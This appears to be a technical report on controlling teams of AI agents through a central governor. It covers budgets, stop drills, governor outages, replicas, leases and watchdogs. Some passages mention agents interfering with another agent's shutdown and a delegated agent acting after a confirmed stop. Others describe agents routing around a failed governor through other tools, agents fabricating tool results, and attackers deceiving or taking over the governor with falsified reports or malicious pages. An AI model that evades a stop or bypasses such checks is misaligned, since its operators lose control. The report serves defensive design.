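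A subtask can enter recovery if it has used up its budget, triggered an anomaly rule or hit a temporary fault. The Host first freezes normal work and determines what happened to each outside action, so that it retries only those that never ran. A faulty setup, such as a tool that no longer matches its description, ends the run without a recovery attempt.

For a retry, the Host builds a new conversation from verified facts instead of continuing the agent's old one. It leaves out any results it has withheld, so an attacker's text doesn't reappear in the retry.

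The shorter conversation also makes the pool last longer. In the example team, the 10% pool is 100,000 tokens. Assuming each call writes 2,000 tokens and lengthens the next input by the same amount, the pool would cover three calls if the coder resumed with 23,000 tokens of input and a quote of 40,000. It would cover six if the Host cut the first input to 5,000 tokens and the quote to 22,000.

Chen and colleagues tested recovery with Qwen3.8-Flash under the three attacks described earlier, averaging over all four strengths of each attack:

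| Attack | Task success without recovery | Task success with recovery | Recovered subtasks that succeeded | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing context | 21% | 58% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized tool output | 23% | 64% | 81% | 19% |
| Induced errors | 31% | 55% | 59% | 32% |

Both versions had the budgets and the Gateway's checks, so the table shows the harm that strict limits do without recovery. With recovery, the agent's success rate was still 12 to 21 percentage points below the 76% it reached without an attack. Recovery helped least against induced errors, where starting a new conversation doesn't fix a tool that keeps failing.

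Some of the gain may come from extra tokens. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the version without recovery could spend the pool's 10% on normal work. The pool's low average use also doesn't prove that 10% is enough. The averages cover all runs, including those that never needed recovery, so a few runs may have emptied their pool.

### Proving that the whole team has stopped

The only way to find out whether a stop works is to try it on a running team of agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill. The drill checks that agents given a stop order have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article says agents must be tested as a team and cites the July attack on Hugging Face, where about 700 of OpenAI's agents acted together. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* gives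 another reason to test them together, citing a controlled study in which agents sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes giving an agent several harmless changes to make and withdrawing its permission halfway through, while a notification and an account update are still waiting. To test the example team this way, the operator could start all five agents on copies of the file store and the ticket system. The operator would order the whole run to stop once the coder has a test running in the background, one researcher has started a sub-agent, and the orchestrator has an email in the queue and a ticket update due in ten minutes.

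Evidence that the system has stopped must come from outside the governor. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system that confirms a stop on screen while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The operator should therefore read the logs of the ticket system, the email server, the model provider and the network, and try each agent's old credentials to see whether any service still accepts them.

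The observation has to last longer than the longest delay in the system. If a session key is valid for 15 minutes, five minutes without activity are weak evidence that the system has stopped. The operator should also decide beforehand how fast the stop must be. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers in July, but the example team's entire run takes only an hour.

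The drill's record should contain:

- who gave the order, when, and which agents it covered
- when each service last accepted a call from the run, according to its own log
- the tokens and tool calls used after the order
- which old credentials the operator tried and how each service responded
- every process that was still running and when it ended
- what happened to each queued action and each call in flight
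- the time at which the governor reported that the run had stopped

If a service accepted a call after the permitted delay, the drill failed, whatever the governor reported. The operator should repeat the drill with the stop at different moments, such as during a file save or a provider outage, and again whenever the team gets a new tool. A few clean results can't rule out rare faults.

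## What happens when the governor itself fails

A stop drill tests whether the agents obey a working governor. But the governor can fail too, and because every call passes through it, its failures affect the whole team. It can crash, become overloaded, rely on outdated records, apply a wrong rule everywhere at once, or come under an attacker's influence. The agents receive only the governor's replies, so each failure looks different to them:

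| Failure | What the agents receive | What they may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No reply, or a connection error | Retry, look for another route or make up a result |
| Overload | Correct replies that come late, and some timeouts | Send the same request again, which lengthens the queue |
| Outdated records | Normal replies, some of them wrong | Overspend or overwrite newer work |
| Wrong rule everywhere | Refusals of valid calls, or approvals of forbidden ones | Give up useful work, or do something the company forbids |
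| Deception or takeover | Normal replies | Carry out an attacker's action with approval |

When the governor crashes or is overloaded, work stalls and somebody soon notices. Failures caused by outdated records, a rule that is too loose or a successful attack can be harder to notice, because the agents may all stay busy and the governor may still reply on time. Availability measures only how often the governor answers, so it doesn't cover these failures.

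### Crashes and lost time

If agents need the governor's approval for every call, they all stop whenever it is down. In a 30-day month, that means 7.2 hours of downtime at 99% availability, about 43 minutes at 99.9%, and about four minutes at 99.99%.

A governor usually has several parts that all have to work. If the gateway, the ledger's database and the store of rules are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the governor is available 99.7% of the time (0.999³), which raises downtime to about 130 minutes a month.

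The damage also depends on how the downtime is spread. A single 43-minute outage would affect about 0.24% of one-hour runs that start at random times, but it could take up most of an affected run's hour. Forty-three one-minute outages would affect about 6% of runs but delay most of them by only a minute.

The operator has to decide beforehand whether an outage counts toward the run's time limit. If it does, a ten-minute outage leaves the example team 50 minutes to work. If it doesn't, a background script that an agent started earlier can run unsupervised for ten extra minutes.

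A timeout at the governor looks to an agent like a timeout at the tool behind it, and Kaynar and colleagues found that agents sometimes make up an answer when a tool breaks. The harness should therefore recognise that the governor is down, pause the agent and resume it later, so that the model never has to interpret the error.

### Delay before the governor reaches its limit

Overload is mainly a risk for governors that use a language model. A model that takes two seconds to review a call can handle 0.5 calls a second. Five agents that each act every five seconds send one call a second, so the queue grows by one call every two seconds. After a minute, 30 calls are waiting and a new call has to wait a minute for review, and after ten minutes the wait is ten minutes.

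The queue grows without limit only if the agents keep sending calls at the same rate. If each agent waits for a reply before sending another call, no more than five calls can be pending, and the team slows down. The governor completes only 0.5 reviews a second, so each agent can act at most once every ten seconds. This protection fails if an agent times out and resends its call while the old one is still in the queue.

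Delays become long well before demand reaches capacity. The simplest queueing formula gives the average time from a request to its reply:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

It assumes that one reviewer handles calls in order, that calls arrive at random, and that the length of reviews varies randomly around its average. With a capacity of 0.5 calls a second, the formula gives these times:

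| Calls per second | Each of five agents acts every | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 s | 20% | 2.5 s |
| 0.25 | 20 s | 50% | 4 s |
| 0.40 | 12.5 s | 80% | 10 s |
| 0.45 | 11.1 s | 90% | 20 s |
| 0.49 | 10.2 s | 98% | 100 s |

The delay rises because calls arrive in clusters. The governor can't use idle time to review calls that haven't arrived yet, so each cluster forms a queue. Making all reviews the same length would reduce the delay but not prevent it. If every review took exactly two seconds, the average time at 80% of capacity would be six seconds instead of ten.

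In a normal run, the coder makes ten model calls and ten tool calls. If each were reviewed, the coder would wait 50 seconds in total with the reviewer at 20% of capacity, and nearly seven minutes at 90%. Adding a second reviewer would raise capacity to one call a second, exactly the rate at which calls arrive, so it wouldn't solve the original problem. It works better to have code handle nine calls in ten, so that the reviewing model receives 0.1 calls a second and replies in 2.5 seconds on average.

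A governor written in code can also be overloaded if many teams share it. If it must write each reservation to permanent storage before handling the next, and each write takes ten milliseconds, it can handle 100 calls a second, which is the total demand of 100 teams like the one above. The safe number of teams is lower because the governor needs spare capacity to handle clusters of calls.

The same arithmetic applies to human approvers. If each approval takes five minutes, the average time to a decision is 20 minutes at nine requests an hour and an hour at 11, which is as long as the example team's whole run. Reid and colleagues list several system-level failures that concern safety researchers, including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

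### Records that don't match reality

A governor with outdated records answers promptly and applies its rules correctly, but to old information. Suppose it checks the balance in a copy of the ledger that is 30 seconds behind. If each of the five agents has reserved 25,000 tokens in that time, the copy still shows those 125,000 tokens as available, and the governor could approve more calls against all of them.

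An outdated record can also block valid work. If the copy doesn't yet include a settlement, freed tokens still appear reserved, and the governor refuses a call that fits the team's budget. Agents may be able to detect some of these errors. For example, a reviewer that has just saved version 8 of a file would have evidence of a fault if the governor reported version 7 as current. But the coder, which read version 7, would have no such evidence, and the governor would let it overwrite the reviewer's fix.

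Even with fresh readings, a governor can fail if it measures the wrong thing. Google Cloud (2026) reported such a case at a data center in its London region. On 20 October 2026, the only power line in use failed. A second line was live, but workers had opened a switch to disconnect it from the building for repairs. The controller for the emergency generators measured the voltage on the line's side of that switch, so it treated the supply as healthy and didn't start the generators. The batteries ran out, and the main disruption lasted more than six hours.

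The data center's standby controller ran the same logic with the same sensors, so it made the same mistake. When staff tried to switch the building to another supply remotely, the controller blocked them because of the same reading. An agent governor could fail the same way if its backup used the same faulty count and the operator's stop command had to pass a check that relied on that count.

### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

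Service Control, the component that failed in an earlier outage at Google, is much like a governor. It checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. It runs separately in each region and reads its rules from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copied rule changes to all regions almost instantly. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report.

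#### The trigger

On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time to catch faults before they reached every region. But the faulty part ran only after a particular kind of rule change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the release looked successful everywhere.

The code couldn't handle missing values. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets Google activate new code gradually, starting with its own projects. Google says a flag would have exposed the fault before customers were affected.

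#### The spread

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a rule change with blank fields entered the database, and within seconds every region had a copy. Service Control crashed when it tried to use the missing values, and crashed again each time it restarted and read the same fields. Requests failed with error 503 (service unavailable). The failures affected Google Cloud, the Workspace office programs and Google's security products. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) adds that Spotify and some Cloudflare services also had problems.

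Google's engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which was ready to deploy after about 25 minutes and in place after 40. Regions then began to recover, starting with the smaller ones.

#### The surge on restart

In us-central1, one of the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database that held the rules. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, in which each program waits a random time before retrying and waits longer after each failure. Google had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

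TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), which reproduces Google's first, shorter report, gives the outage's duration as three hours. A service with 99.9% availability would take more than four months to accumulate that much downtime. The rule with blank fields caused a crash in every region, and the recovery from that crash then caused an overload.

Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. Google's public status page depended on the failed systems, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that as well.

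#### The promised changes

Google first froze all changes to Service Control and all manual rule updates. It then promised to:

- separate Service Control's functions, so that if one check fails, the service can still let requests through
- spread globally copied data in stages, with time to detect faults
- put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag that is off by default
- improve error handling and testing
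- make sure that its systems use randomised exponential backoff
- keep monitoring and customer notices running when Google Cloud is down

### Which lessons apply to agents

Google had released the code gradually but not the data that triggered the fault. The case for releasing rules in stages also applies to agents. An operator who changes a spending rule could try the change on one test run, then on one run in a hundred, then on all runs. Stop orders are an exception because they must reach every agent at once, so the operator should test the code that handles them before anyone needs to send one.

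An agent governor can also face a surge when it restarts. Suppose 500 agents in 100 teams share a governor that handles 100 calls a second, and every agent sends a request the moment it returns. The governor needs five seconds to clear these requests. With the layered retries described earlier, the 500 requests can become 13,500, which take 135 seconds. Many would time out in the queue, and the agents would send them again. If the agents spread their first requests randomly over a minute, the governor would receive about eight a second.

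The operator's alarms also have to work without the governor. The off switch for a faulty rule has to be faster than Google's, which took 40 minutes, because that is two thirds of the example team's run.

The promise to let requests through when a check fails is harder to apply to agents. A customer who exceeds a cloud quota for an hour uses too much of a shared resource, which Google can often tolerate. An agent allowed through because a check failed might email customers about unfinished work, and nobody can take the emails back. Whether the governor fails open (allows the action) or fails closed (blocks it) therefore has to depend on the action.

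The example team's work in progress would also fare differently, because the team needs approval for each step and would stop at its next call. BTW Media's *One policy every region* notes that, according to Google, the primary failure didn't directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. A virtual machine that was already running didn't need Service Control's approval for each step.

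An ordinary program that receives a 503 error follows its retry rule or fails, but an agent may try another tool that has the same effect, such as a shell command instead of the file store. If that tool bypasses the governor, the outage leads to unapproved work as well as stopping approved work.

### Deception and takeover

A governor made of code can only be as accurate as its inputs. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that usage reports are honest. If someone falsifies them, the ledger shows spending within the limit even though the actual bill exceeds it. If false evidence causes a test program to mark every item on the checklist as passed, the governor ends the run as finished.

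A malicious web page can mislead a model that reviews calls just as it misleads the agents, so the reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from theirs. Suppose a researcher agent and a reviewing model are each misled by a malicious page 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the page gets past both 1% of the time. If both use the same model and always fail on the same pages, it gets past both 10% of the time, and the review adds no protection. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the general problem that agents built on similar models have correlated weaknesses.

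Taking over the governor gives an attacker more power than deceiving it. The attacker could use every password the gateway holds, change the ledger and approve any action. The agents would still receive replies in the usual form, so the operator would need evidence from outside the governor, such as the results of a stop drill, to detect the takeover.

### Experiments with central and distributed teams

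These risks would be a reason to distribute control if a distributed system worked as well as a central one. Three experiments compare central and distributed control, but they provide only indirect evidence because none tests a separate governor that can refuse calls.

#### Where to put the quality check

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, a paper for the conference ICAIR, compared three ways to check the output of a small team. One agent classified a question, another retrieved information and drafted an answer, and a third shortened it. The central version checked only the final answer. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own work and could try again. The hybrid version decided when to check based on measures such as confidence in the retrieved information. All three versions answered the same 50 questions:

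| Version | Task completion | Relevance | Transparency | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
| Distributed | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

The distributed version took nearly five times as long because it made more checks and retries. A central governor that checked every step would lose much of its speed advantage. The small differences in task completion mean little, since one question out of 50 can change an average by up to 0.02. A language model gave the scores, and the same evaluation software also ran the checks during the work, so an independent judge might not confirm the quality results.

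Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee also write that a central controller can become a bottleneck and that its failure can stop the system. They didn't test either claim, because they didn't overload the central check or switch it off in their experiment.

#### How errors grow in different structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much larger comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. In the independent structure, a program joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised structure, the agents debated. In the central structure, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. The hybrid structure combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between agents.

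The widely quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of the extra effort that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that a team gives 17 times as many wrong answers. Average success rates show a much smaller difference:

| Structure | Error amplification in the work records | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Extra reasoning turns |
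|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | – |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 58% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 263% |
| Central | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 285% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 515% |

The relative failure rates follow from the success rates in the table. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. In their statistical model, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.66). They used a single amplification value for each structure across all task sets, so the effect of amplification is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between the structures.

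The comparison between 17.2 and 4.4 is also between a team without checks and a team with them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of centralising the checks. Amplification was 4.4 with central checks and 7.8 with distributed ones, but the decentralised structure solved slightly more tasks.

Results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions in parallel, centrally coordinated teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, they scored 50.3% lower. The orchestrator caught some kinds of error well. For example, agents overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases under central coordination, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents.

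In a smaller test on web research tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, in all three model families. This suggests that workers can partly make up for a poor orchestrator. They can't make up for a poor governor this way, because even a highly capable worker can't override a refusal from the gateway.

#### What happens when one agent is faulty

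In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three team structures, on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat teams where all agents talked to each other, and 23.7% in linear teams where each agent passed its work to the next.

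Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. The example team has only one coder, so its orchestrator couldn't make this comparison. Inserted errors sometimes improved results, especially in one of the two hierarchical systems, and this reduced the average loss for hierarchies. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

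The experiment also never tested a fault in the agent that gave the final output. In every system, the faulty agent was a worker, such as a coder or a debater. The experiment therefore measured how well a sound central agent contains a worker's errors, but not how far a central agent's own errors spread.

Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first added an agent, the Inspector, that reviewed and corrected messages between the others. The Inspector is closer to a governor than an orchestrator is, although it corrected text and didn't enforce limits. The second remedy instructed every agent to challenge the messages it received. Using both worked best in the two more vulnerable systems and recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance, so central and distributed checks can complement each other.

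### Contained errors and shared errors

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) covers the opposite case, an error that starts at a point many agents depend on. In its tests, a false statement was planted in the instructions of the agent that receives the task. In teams that work as a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. According to the paper's model, it can spread faster in closely connected teams because an agent may receive the same error from several others. If each exposure has a 30% chance of convincing an agent, three independent exposures have a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

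A governor's error spreads more easily than an agent's, because the gateway applies a wrong rule to every call whether or not the agents accept it. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) argues more generally that failures are more likely to spread upward from the lower layers of an AI system, because the upper layers depend on the lower ones, but it provides no data.

A simple model shows how the benefits and costs compare. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers workers that make independent errors on separate subtasks, where one surviving error spoils the result. A central hub catches each error with probability d. If n workers each make an error with probability p, the result is wrong with probability

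1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With four workers and an error rate of 10% each, 34% of results are wrong without a hub. A hub that catches half of the errors reduces this to 19%, and one that catches none leaves it at 34%. Four workers can't raise the failure rate more than fourfold in this model, so the model can't explain the factor of 17.2 that Kim and colleagues report for teams of similar size, which measures something different.

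The model leaves out the hub's own errors. If the hub independently ruins a share h of all runs, the probability of a correct result is (1 − h) times what it was. With the numbers above, the hub still reduces total failures as long as h is below about 19%. If it ruins 1% of runs, the overall failure rate rises from 18.5% to 19.4%, compared with 34% without a hub.

On average, then, even a fairly unreliable hub can be worthwhile, but its failures may come all at once. Over 1,000 runs, independent workers without a hub would spoil about 344 results at scattered times, and the company could repeat those runs. A hub that ruins 1% of runs might ruin ten in a row on one afternoon by applying the same wrong rule. If that rule only blocks work, the company loses an afternoon, but if it lets every team send customers the wrong tax rate, repeating the runs won't undo the damage.

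## Reducing dependence on one governor

Even a very reliable governor will sometimes fail, so the operator also has to limit how much of the team's work depends on it at any moment. The first step is to decide what should happen to each kind of action when the governor doesn't respond.

### Failing open or closed, action by action

A system fails open if it lets actions through when the governor can't answer, and fails closed if it blocks them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) accepts only failing closed as the default where regulation requires the governor's guarantees, and it counts a timeout as a refusal. The robot control system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also fails closed, but the paper warns that halting a time-critical operation can itself cause failures. In *Governed MCP*, a model must check every tool call. If that model is unavailable, the system denies all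 tool calls by all agents until the model recovers.

A single setting for every action is therefore too crude. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from a language model, blocks ordinary actions when its check fails but allows a few emergency actions the operator approved in advance. The robot may still stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help.

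For the example team, the choice depends on whether somebody can undo the action and whether its safety depends on information that only the governor has, such as the current balance:

| Action | If the governor doesn't answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a page the team has already stored | Proceed | It changes nothing |
| Save to the agent's own copy of the code | Proceed | Tests check the copy before anyone merges it |
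| Call a model, search the web or read a ticket | Proceed within an allowance | It uses a shared budget |
| Save to the shared file store | Block | Nothing can check the file's version |
| Open, change or close a ticket | Block | Another agent may have done it already |
| Email a customer or make a payment | Block | Nobody can reliably undo it |
| Stop the agent's own scripts or alert a person | Proceed | Blocking it would make the outage more dangerous |

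The gateway has to store this table, because the governor can't apply it during its own outage. The gateway should also record every action it lets through, so that the governor can add it to the ledger later. If the gateway is down too, agents can do only what needs no connection, such as editing their own copies, and the harness must never contact a tool directly. *AuthGuard-R* has the same rule for robots, whose controllers must not carry out a model's raw command when the authorisation program has crashed.

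### Replicas that agree by majority

Running several copies of the governor, called replicas, makes outages rarer. The copies need a common ledger, since two copies with separate ledgers could both approve a call against the same tokens. Raft, an algorithm that Ongaro and Ousterhout published in 2014, keeps such records consistent. With three copies, it works like this:

1. One copy is the leader and handles all requests. When an agent asks for 40,000 tokens, the leader writes the reservation to its log and sends it to the other two copies.
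2. Once one of them confirms that it has stored the entry, two of the three copies have it. The leader then approves the call.
3. If the other copies receive nothing from the leader for a while, one of them asks for votes to become the new leader. It needs two of the three votes, including its own, and a copy refuses its vote if the candidate's log is less up to date than its own.

Any two majorities of three copies share at least one copy, so a new leader always has the reservations that the old one approved. The system can survive the loss of one copy if it has three, and of two if it has five. With four copies it can still survive only one loss, because a majority of four is three.

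If each copy is available 99.9% of the time and the copies fail independently, two of the three are down together for only about eight seconds in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes of downtime for a single copy. Each reservation requires an extra message between copies, which usually adds a few milliseconds within one data center.

The eight-second figure is too optimistic because replicas often fail together. They apply the same entries in the same order, so a rule with a blank field that crashes one copy will also crash the other two, as Google's outage showed. If a rule is wrong but doesn't cause a crash, all three copies will give the same wrong answer.

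Not every record needs this much coordination. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that most rules still work if the copies catch up with each other after a short delay, while the most sensitive rules may need all copies to agree first. The team's balance needs that agreement, but a count of an agent's warnings can be slightly out of date.

Replicas also don't help an agent that has lost its connection to the majority. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* proves that no algorithm can let disconnected agents keep spending from a shared balance without risking an overspend. Suppose the budget has one unit left, and the coder and the reviewer both know this when the connection between them breaks. If only one of them needs the unit, a system that keeps working during the break must let that agent spend it. If both need it, neither side can tell that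 the other needs it too, so both spend it. To prevent this and keep working, the system must decide before the break which agent owns the unit.

### Allowances that agents can use offline

An allowance settles in advance who owns which tokens. O'Neil (1986) worked out the principle for databases in *The Escrow Transactional Method*. Some transactions take a long time, for example because a person has to make a decision halfway through, and locking a stock figure for that long would block everybody else. An earlier method tested the figure at the start and again at the end, so a transaction could pass the first test and still fail the second.

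O'Neil's method reserves the quantity at the first test, which guarantees that the transaction can use it later. Suppose a pool has 100,000 tokens and two agents have each reserved 20,000. The pool will end up with between 60,000 and 100,000 tokens, depending on how much they use, so the database tests the next request against 60,000. The database stores a record of each reservation alongside the balance, so the reservations survive a crash.

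A reservation applies this principle to a single call. An allowance covers several calls, so an agent can continue when it loses contact with the governor but can still reach the model provider. A small gateway next to each agent must check the allowance. Each gateway needs its own password for the provider, so the operator has five places to protect instead of one.

Suppose the team has 100,000 tokens left and five agents that each use 500 tokens a second. The governor can either give each agent an allowance of 20,000 or let them all spend from the common balance and report their use every 60 seconds:

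| | Allowances of 20,000 | Reports every 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible overspend | None | 150,000 tokens |
| Tokens that may lie idle | Up to 100,000 | None |
| Work possible without contact | 40 seconds per agent | No limit |

The agents overspend by 150,000 tokens (5 × 500 × 60) if the budget runs out just after a report and the next report arrives on time. If the connection is down for ten minutes, they can use 1.5 million tokens. Reporting every eight seconds would reduce the largest overspend to 20,000 tokens, but only while the connection works.

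The allowances can't exceed the total, but agents can't use tokens held by another agent. If four agents are waiting for the coder, the 80,000 tokens they hold go unused while the coder runs out. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* suggests sizing allowances by expected demand, keeping small reserves in several places and redistributing tokens before a planned disconnection.

An allowance also has to cover at least one call. The 20,000 tokens in the example wouldn't cover a call quoted at 40,000. At 500 tokens a second, they would last 40 seconds, which isn't enough for a long outage. At about 56 tokens a second per agent, the average pace that uses up a million tokens in an hour, they would last six minutes. The limit on tool calls can be divided the same way, but version checks can't, so an offline coder should save only to its own copy.

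*Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating language-model agents, already handles budgets this way. An agent that hands over work transfers part of its own budget to the agent receiving it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100,000 tokens could transfer −20,000 and end up with 120,000. The next version fixed this.

*Token Budgets* prevents another mistake, spending the same budget twice, before the program runs. It represents a budget as an object in the programming language Rust that code can pass on or split but not copy. If code uses a budget after passing it on, the compiler rejects the program. This protection applies only within the running program, so it doesn't cover a crash or a lost message between two machines.

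### Leases and the danger of taking a budget back

The governor should grant allowances as leases, which expire after a set time, so that an agent that loses contact can't keep its allowance forever. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for file servers. A workstation that loads a file receives a lease of, say, ten seconds, and nobody can change the file during the lease unless the workstation agrees. If the workstation stops responding, the server waits for the lease to expire before making the change.

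A shorter lease frees a lost agent's tokens sooner but needs more renewals. In the system that Gray and Cheriton studied, a server using ten-second leases needed a tenth as many messages to keep copies consistent as it did without leases. Longer leases reduced the number little further.

The holder must stop slightly before the lease ends, because the lease takes time to arrive and clocks differ. Gray and Cheriton subtract the delivery time and the clock difference from the term. If the coder's lease runs for 60 seconds, the message takes two seconds, and the clocks may differ by three, the coder's gateway may start calls for 55 seconds. After that, it blocks new calls until the governor renews the lease. Losing contact therefore stops the coder without a stop order having to reach it. But a network fault lasting a minute will also stop healthy agents.

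The governor can't safely treat an agent's tokens as unused just because its lease has expired. Suppose the coder has a lease on 20,000 tokens and loses its connection to the governor. At second 50, the coder's gateway sends a call that could use up to 15,000 tokens. At second 60, after the lease has expired, the governor has received no report, so it treats all 20,000 tokens as unused and gives them to the reviewer, which uses them. At second 80, the coder's call ends after using 15,000 tokens. The two agents have used 35,000 tokens from a budget of 20,000, although neither exceeded its own allowance and the coder started no call after its lease expired.

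*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* prevents this with two conditions. The first is called fencing. Each allowance carries a number, and before the governor hands the tokens to another agent, it gives every gateway a higher number, so that the gateways refuse new calls carrying the old one. Fencing doesn't cancel calls that a gateway has already accepted, so the second condition is that the governor has proof of what happened to each of them. In the example, the governor can't determine that 5,000 of the 20,000 tokens are unused until it gets the records from the coder's gateway. If the proof never comes, the operator has to treat the tokens as lost.

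The researchers tested the rules with an exhaustive search of a small model, which had two agents and two units of budget. The search covered 16,592 states and found no violation. They also built a prototype with two programs and separate databases, which passed ten tests in which they killed a program nine times. A version that returned budget after a timeout failed both kinds of test, as it should. However, the prototype used no live AI model, and the researchers checked budget transfers between separate stores only in the small models and by proof.

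A governor that restarts after a crash must still honour the leases it granted earlier. In Gray and Cheriton's simplest solution, the server stores only the length of the longest lease it has granted and waits that long after a restart before allowing changes. They considered a full record on disk too slow for short leases. A governor that already writes each reservation to permanent storage can record its leases there too. After a restart, it can then identify which 20,000 tokens belong to the coder and keep working with the rest.

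### Layers and an independent watchdog

Replicas, allowances and leases all rely on the governor's own rules and records. If the ledger shows 400,000 tokens when the team has used 900,000, the governor will keep renewing allowances. A second limit helps here only if it has a separate source of information.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, a guide for its customers, recommends setting budgets for each cycle of an agent's loop, each task and each day, and slowing agents down before shutting them off. The example team might cap the output of each call, the tokens in each run at one million, and the company's total use each day. The daily cap contains the damage if many runs go wrong at once. But if all three caps rely on the same ledger, one counting error can make all three fail.

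A watchdog is a separate program that checks whether another program is still working properly. For a governor, it should run on a different machine with its own passwords, and it should read the token count from the model provider instead of the ledger. It can then apply two crude rules:

- If the provider reports more than 1,200,000 tokens for the run, the watchdog cuts the agents' network connection.
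- If the governor has been silent for longer than the longest lease and call together, and the provider still reports new use, the watchdog also cuts the connection, because somebody is using the model without permission.

The margin of 200,000 tokens keeps small differences in counting from ending a healthy run. The longer the provider's figures are delayed, the further the team can exceed the limit. If the figures arrive five minutes late and the five agents each use 500 tokens a second, the team can use another 750,000 tokens before the watchdog reacts.

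A spending cap at the provider is cruder still, but it keeps working if an attacker takes over both the governor and the watchdog, provided neither has the password for changing the cap. The operator needs a separate account or key for each run, because a cap on a shared key would also stop other runs. Not every provider offers separate caps, and some caps may take effect late, so the operator should test the delay with a small cap. The governor's reviewing model also needs a separate key, or the cap will stop the reviewer along with the agents.

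A good reason to keep these rules crude is that monitoring can be unreliable. In tests in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, the components that watched the robot missed 38.7% of violations and detected a person standing too close only 24.8% of the time. A token total is much easier to measure. The paper leaves a watchdog for the governing layer itself to future work.

The watchdog can fail too. A false alarm stops a healthy run, and because the watchdog cuts the connection, it may interrupt a save or leave a ticket half-finished. If the run stops whenever the watchdog stops responding, the team depends on another component. Alerting a person when the watchdog fails is usually enough, since the governor is still enforcing the limits. A cap at the provider stops only model calls, so scripts that agents have already started can continue.

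### Releasing rules in stages

Replicas of the governor don't stop a wrong rule, because they all apply it, so the operator has to limit how many runs it reaches. Among the common problems it sees, AWS lists teams applying cost-saving changes to all their agents without a comparison test. A new rule for the governor carries the same risk.

Before a new rule affects any run, the operator can test it on recorded calls or run it alongside the old rule without letting it decide anything. *Agent libOS* can run a classifier for approval requests in this second way, recording what the classifier would have decided but keeping the existing decision. The operator should also test the new rule on damaged inputs, such as blank fields, since an ordinary day's calls may contain none.

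Even if the rule is then tried on a few runs first, the trial can easily miss a rare fault. If a rule wrongly blocks work in one run out of 200, there is a 61% chance that 100 trial runs show no problem (0.995¹⁰⁰). The chance drops below 5% only after about 600 runs. If the trial covers 1% of all runs, that takes about 60,000 runs in total, so for most companies the recorded calls are the more practical test for rare faults.

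During the trial, two versions of the rules are in force, so an agent whose call fails at a copy of the governor with the new version may succeed at a copy that still has the old one. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), which uses insurance decisions as its example, treats the inability to determine which version of a policy applies as a separate type of failure. Its control layer stores the version with each approval. The example team's governor should do the same and use one version for the whole run, except for urgent corrections. Staged release also delays corrections, so the operator needs a tested way to withdraw a bad rule everywhere at once.

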